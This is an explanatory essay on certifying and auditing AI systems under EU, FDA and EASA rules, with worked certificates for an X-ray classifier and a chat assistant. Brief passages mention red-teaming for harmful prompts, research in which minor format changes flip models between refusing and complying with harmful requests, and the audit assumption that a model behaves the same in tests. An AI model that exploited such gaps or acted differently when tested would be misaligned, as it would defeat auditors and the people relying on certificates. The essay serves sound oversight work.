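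## Using certificates in audits and approval rules

Regulators already have to decide when a changed AI system needs new approval. The rules of the European Union and the US medical-device regulator rely on test evidence and monitoring. European aviation guidance also calls for a mathematical bound, but not a bound on drift.

### The European Union's rule on changes

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before such a system goes on sale, it must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Recital 128, which explains the rule on later changes, a system counts as new and needs another assessment if its intended purpose changes or if a change, such as a different operating system or software architecture, may affect its compliance. Changes that result from a system continuing to learn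 in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

The rule therefore depends on whether the provider planned the change as well as on how much the system's behaviour changes. A provider could use a stability bound to argue that an unplanned change leaves compliance intact, or that every planned change stays within a limit. But the Act does not require one, and Levy and Perl point out that its articles on risk management and robustness require documentation without specifying the form of evidence.

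CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, applies the rule to hypothetical cases, including one where a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version. Whether this needs a new assessment depends on whether the change was foreseen in the original assessment, so providers have a reason to describe their planned changes broadly.

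Another case shows why approving systems separately may not be enough. A hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to monitor patients on the ward afterwards for deterioration. The ward monitor sets its alarm thresholds from the risk scores. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under an approved change plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward monitor may now receive scores outside the range on which its developer validated it, and its performance may decline even though nobody has changed it. A certificate for the ward monitor would have to list the risk scores as an input and require a check whenever their source changes.

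Providers must also monitor their systems after release, following a plan included in the technical documentation. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027.

As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for systems embedded in products now start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The recitals of the Omnibus cite delays in writing technical standards and setting up national assessment frameworks. Even with the December 2027 start date, providers of stand-alone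 systems may receive the monitoring template only three months before they need it.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a device when it approves the device. Congress wrote this option into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan also sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test the changes, including data collection, retraining and the performance criteria each new version must meet. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the described changes without a new submission.

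This regime requires test evidence against criteria fixed in advance, not a mathematical bound. Absolute criteria, such as a minimum share of tumours detected, prevent a series of small declines from adding up unnoticed, which can happen when each version only has to perform nearly as well as its predecessor.

A change plan also works only if somebody records the changes. In Med Device Online's *CSV Assumes The AI System Sits Still — It Doesn't* (2026), a compliance consultant describes a validation file with every signature in order. The model behind it had been retrained twice since the plan was approved, but nobody had opened a change record, and no log showed an error.

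### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term *learning assurance* for the planned steps that show a trained model meets its requirements and copes with new data. In its 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and verify the trained model's stability and robustness. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the stated limits. The paper covers only models that stop learning before approval, so it offers no route to approval for a model that keeps training in service.

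EASA also asks for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, which limit how much worse a model performs on new cases than on those already examined. With 10,000 independent test cases, for example, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate. Like other limits based on sampling, this one does not cover distribution shift, which the monitoring has to detect.

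### Continuous updating or certificates before release

In its June 2026 announcement of Vassilev's proof, NIST argued against "one and done" security for AI. It recommends that organisations

- employ "red teams" to look for harmful prompts before attackers find them,
- keep updating the guardrails against newly discovered prompts,
- prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

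The aim is to make finding a new weakness cost more than attackers can afford. This advice applies to deliberate attacks through prompts, not to ageing sensors or routine retraining.

Amo Alonso and Pavone, by contrast, think a regulator could require certificates before deployment without waiting for solutions to harder problems. The two positions conflict over updates. A developer who adds a filter rule every week, in line with NIST's advice, creates 52 new versions of the deployed system a year. If every change invalidated the certificate, each security fix would have to wait for an auditor or run uncertified. Waiting could leave users exposed to an attack that the developer already knows how to stop.

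An approval rule can avoid this by certifying properties that the updates cannot break. Suppose an auditor has proved that a system never displays a customer's password, and a new filter can only replace an answer with a fixed refusal. The proof still holds, because the refusal contains no password. The filter might refuse too many harmless requests, but ordinary testing can reveal that. For updates that could break a certified property, a regulator can approve the procedure for testing and releasing them, as the FDA does.

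Amo Alonso and Pavone also expect safety work to continue after approval. They argue that a controller has to monitor the model as it runs and correct it, because safety requirements depend on the user, the task and the surroundings, which no training procedure can cover in advance.

### What a certificate has to record

Someone who was not at the audit should be able to read a certificate and decide whether it still applies. The certificate therefore has to record the system's version and configuration, the specification, the input domain, the assumptions and how each will be monitored, the confidence level, and what would make the certificate invalid. The version record must include a hash or attestation that covers the prompts, filters and tools as well as the weights.

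Levy and Perl's worked example is an emergency-braking camera for cars. They set the acceptable failure probability at one in a billion per hour of operation, but compare this limit with the share of slightly altered images that the network misclassifies, which is a rate per image. At 30 images a second, one error in a billion images means about one error in 9,300 hours. A single misread image doesn't necessarily prevent the car from braking, but the specification has to define how errors per image translate into failures per hour.

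The confidence level determines how much evidence the auditor needs. Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample size for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they do not give the result. To keep the sampling margin to one in a billion, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take more than 70,000 years to test at a million images a second. With the method behind the 3/n bound, the developer would need about 4.6 billion images without an error.

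Their method alters each individual picture at random many times. To need fewer samples, it assumes that the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer follows a normal distribution, and it uses the fitted curve to calculate how often that confidence would cross a threshold. A value with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded lies six standard deviations above the mean, where a realistic sample contains no data. A sample can therefore pass a normality test even if the real distribution produces extreme values far more often than the curve predicts.

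Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption can fail. When researchers added random typing errors to the inputs of language models, the scores often failed the normality test. In an exhaustive check, the method's estimates were still within about 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but Levy and Perl would not issue a formal certificate when the scores fail the test. They suggest narrowing the input domain until the scores pass, and marking the excluded inputs as uncertified. The certificate has to list those inputs prominently, because users will still send them.

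For monitoring, Levy and Perl propose a program that recognises inputs outside the certified domain and switches to a safe fallback, such as stopping the car. This protects against some shifts, but it cannot detect when the correct answer to a familiar input has changed. The consultant writing in Med Device Online warns that a drifting model produces no error message or downtime, and recommends checking performance on a labelled sample of real outputs, tracking statistics of the inputs, and counting how often staff override the model and in which direction. If somebody checks the results repeatedly, the statistical test has to be anytime-valid.

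A certificate should end when the recorded version changes outside an approved plan, when a monitored value crosses its limit, or when the specification no longer matches the law or the owner's needs. It also needs an expiry date, in case a monitor fails.

### Whether certificates decay at a known rate

An expiry date could in principle come from a formula. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes that AI agents may take on contracts only up to a limit that depends on their scores in robustness tests. After an audit, each score shrinks with the time t:

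effective score = audited score × e^(−λt)

When an effective score falls below the threshold for the agent's current limit, the agent must pass a new audit or accept a lower limit. Agents also face random spot checks, which become more likely the longer an agent goes without one.

Baxi gives no value for the decay rate λ and reports no measurement of it, so whoever runs the scheme has to choose one, and that choice determines when the certificate expires. An agent that scored 0.90 and needs 0.80 keeps its permission for 12 days if λ is 0.01 per day and for 118 days if λ is 0.001. The formula does at least give shorter certificates to agents that barely passed.

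The justification for the exponential form is weak. Baxi says that the decay begins slowly and then accelerates, but exponential decay is fastest at the start. Baxi also compares the decay to tests in which a model's accuracy declines as its prompt is shortened, but those tests don't measure change over time.

An exponential would be appropriate for a different quantity, the probability that no sudden change in behaviour has happened by time t. If such changes arrive at a constant average rate λ, it is e^(−λt). Multiplying the audited score by this probability gives the expected score only if the agent would score zero after a change.

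Researchers could measure the decay by auditing the same agents every month and recording how their scores change. Because Baxi's scheme ends certification as soon as the weights or architecture change, λ would have to describe decay from the remaining causes, such as new requests, tools and memories. These are unlikely to cause decay at the same rate. A new tool can change an agent's behaviour within hours, while an agent that repeats one closed task may behave the same for a year.

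The contract limit is the more useful idea because it restricts how much is at stake even if nobody can predict drift. But Baxi calculates it from the penalties in an agent's contracts, and the actual damage could be greater than those penalties.

### A medical classifier and a general assistant

The table shows how an auditor could fill in a certificate for each of two systems. The first is a classifier that marks chest X-rays for urgent reading if they may show a collapsed lung. Radiologists still read every X-ray, so the classifier affects only the order. In the audit, it missed 12 of 500 collapsed lungs. The second is a general-purpose chat assistant that can search the web, use tools and remember earlier conversations.

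| Entry | X-ray classifier | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Hash of the weights, image-processing code and alert threshold | Model, prompt, filters and tools, if the provider discloses them; web pages and memories keep changing |
| Specification | Misses at most 4% of collapsed lungs | Single rules, such as "no payment without approval"; no complete rule for "harmless" |
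| Input domain | Frontal X-rays of adults from three named scanner models | Almost any text or file |
| Assumptions | Patients resemble those in the audit; the expert labels are right | Future requests resemble the sample; the judge recognises failures; the model behaves the same in tests |
| Confidence level | 95% | 95% for a failure rate in the sampled period |
| Monitoring | Automatic check of age and scanner; monthly count of missed cases | Checks on a random sample of conversations |
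| End of validity | New scanner model, unplanned update, too many missed cases, or one year | Any change that could affect a certified rule, possibly every week |

Every entry for the classifier can be filled in. It missed 12 of 500 cases in the audit, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at just under 4%, with 95% confidence. If the hospital sees 60 collapsed lungs a month, it could suspend the classifier whenever five or more go unmarked in a month. At the audited miss rate of 2.4%, this rule would suspend the classifier unnecessarily about once in 70 months. If the miss rate rose to 10%, the rule would suspend it in about 73% of months. At 5%, just above the certified limit, that figure would be only 18%, so small violations could last for a long time. The count also depends on radiologists finding the cases that the classifier misses. If they begin to read unmarked X-rays less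 carefully, some misses won't be counted.

A stability bound would add little to this certificate. An auditor might prove that small changes in pixel brightness, such as those from image compression, cannot alter the classifier's decision on particular X-rays. The proof would not cover a new scanner or a different group of patients, so most of the assurance would still come from the test cases and the monthly count.

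For the assistant, the auditor can complete the form for individual rules, such as a payment rule that a small separate program enforces, but the entries for general good behaviour remain largely empty. Small differences between tested and real requests can matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor format changes switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%.

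CERRE identifies a similar gap in the law. General-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment with a defined purpose, so there is no approved baseline to judge a modification against. A company that builds an applicant-ranking tool on top of the assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system, which then needs its own assessment. The law is less clear when personnel staff use the ordinary assistant to compare candidates. For the dedicated tool, the auditor could at least fix the prompt template and specify which documents the tool accepts.

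### Who pays for a false assurance

If the classifier missed 10% of collapsed lungs instead of the certified 4%, the hospital would leave about 72 of 720 cases a year unmarked rather than 29. Some of the 43 additional patients would wait longer for treatment. They would be the first people harmed, although they had no part in choosing the assumptions.

Levy and Perl argue that certificates move responsibility towards the developer. They also suggest that the certified rate could become a legal benchmark, but leave the consequences for liability to later work. Such a benchmark could also protect the developer. If a hospital installed a new scanner and the classifier began to miss cases, the developer could say that the certificate did not cover the scanner, and the hospital could say that nobody had told it to check. The certificate should therefore name who is responsible for each assumption,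 which here would mean the hospital for the scanners, the developer for the software version and the auditor for the sampling.

An audit's reliability also depends on who pays for it. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office is responsible for any required outside assessment of a high-risk system whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include medical devices. The Commission delegates this work to accredited assessment bodies. Each body is paid directly by the provider it is assessing, though the Commission can withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly. The AI Office can fine companies that break the rules and recover its enforcement costs from them, but neither payment compensates the people harmed.

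### What access an auditor needs

An auditor doesn't need the model's weights to certify a failure rate by sampling. Levy and Perl consider this an advantage, because a regulator with little technical capacity could repeat the test after every update. But the auditor needs to use the system with the same prompts, tools and memory as ordinary users, choose the test cases independently, and know how many versions the developer tried. A proof over a region of inputs requires the weights, and a proof about an update requires the weights of both the old and new versions. Monitoring requires logs, incident reports and correct answers to compare with the system's outputs.

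The AI Office has broad powers to obtain such material from the systems it supervises. It can enter business premises, copy records, appoint independent auditors, and order companies to give access to their systems and explain them. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These powers would cover a chat assistant from a company that built its own model, while national authorities would supervise the X-ray classifier.

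Auditors may also need access to versions no longer in use. When Facchini repeated the audit of the investment models, three of the four were no longer available by the original route. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents needed to assess compliance, which could plausibly include old weights. An approval rule could go further and require providers to keep every certified version, with its prompts and filters, for as long as someone might bring a claim about its decisions.
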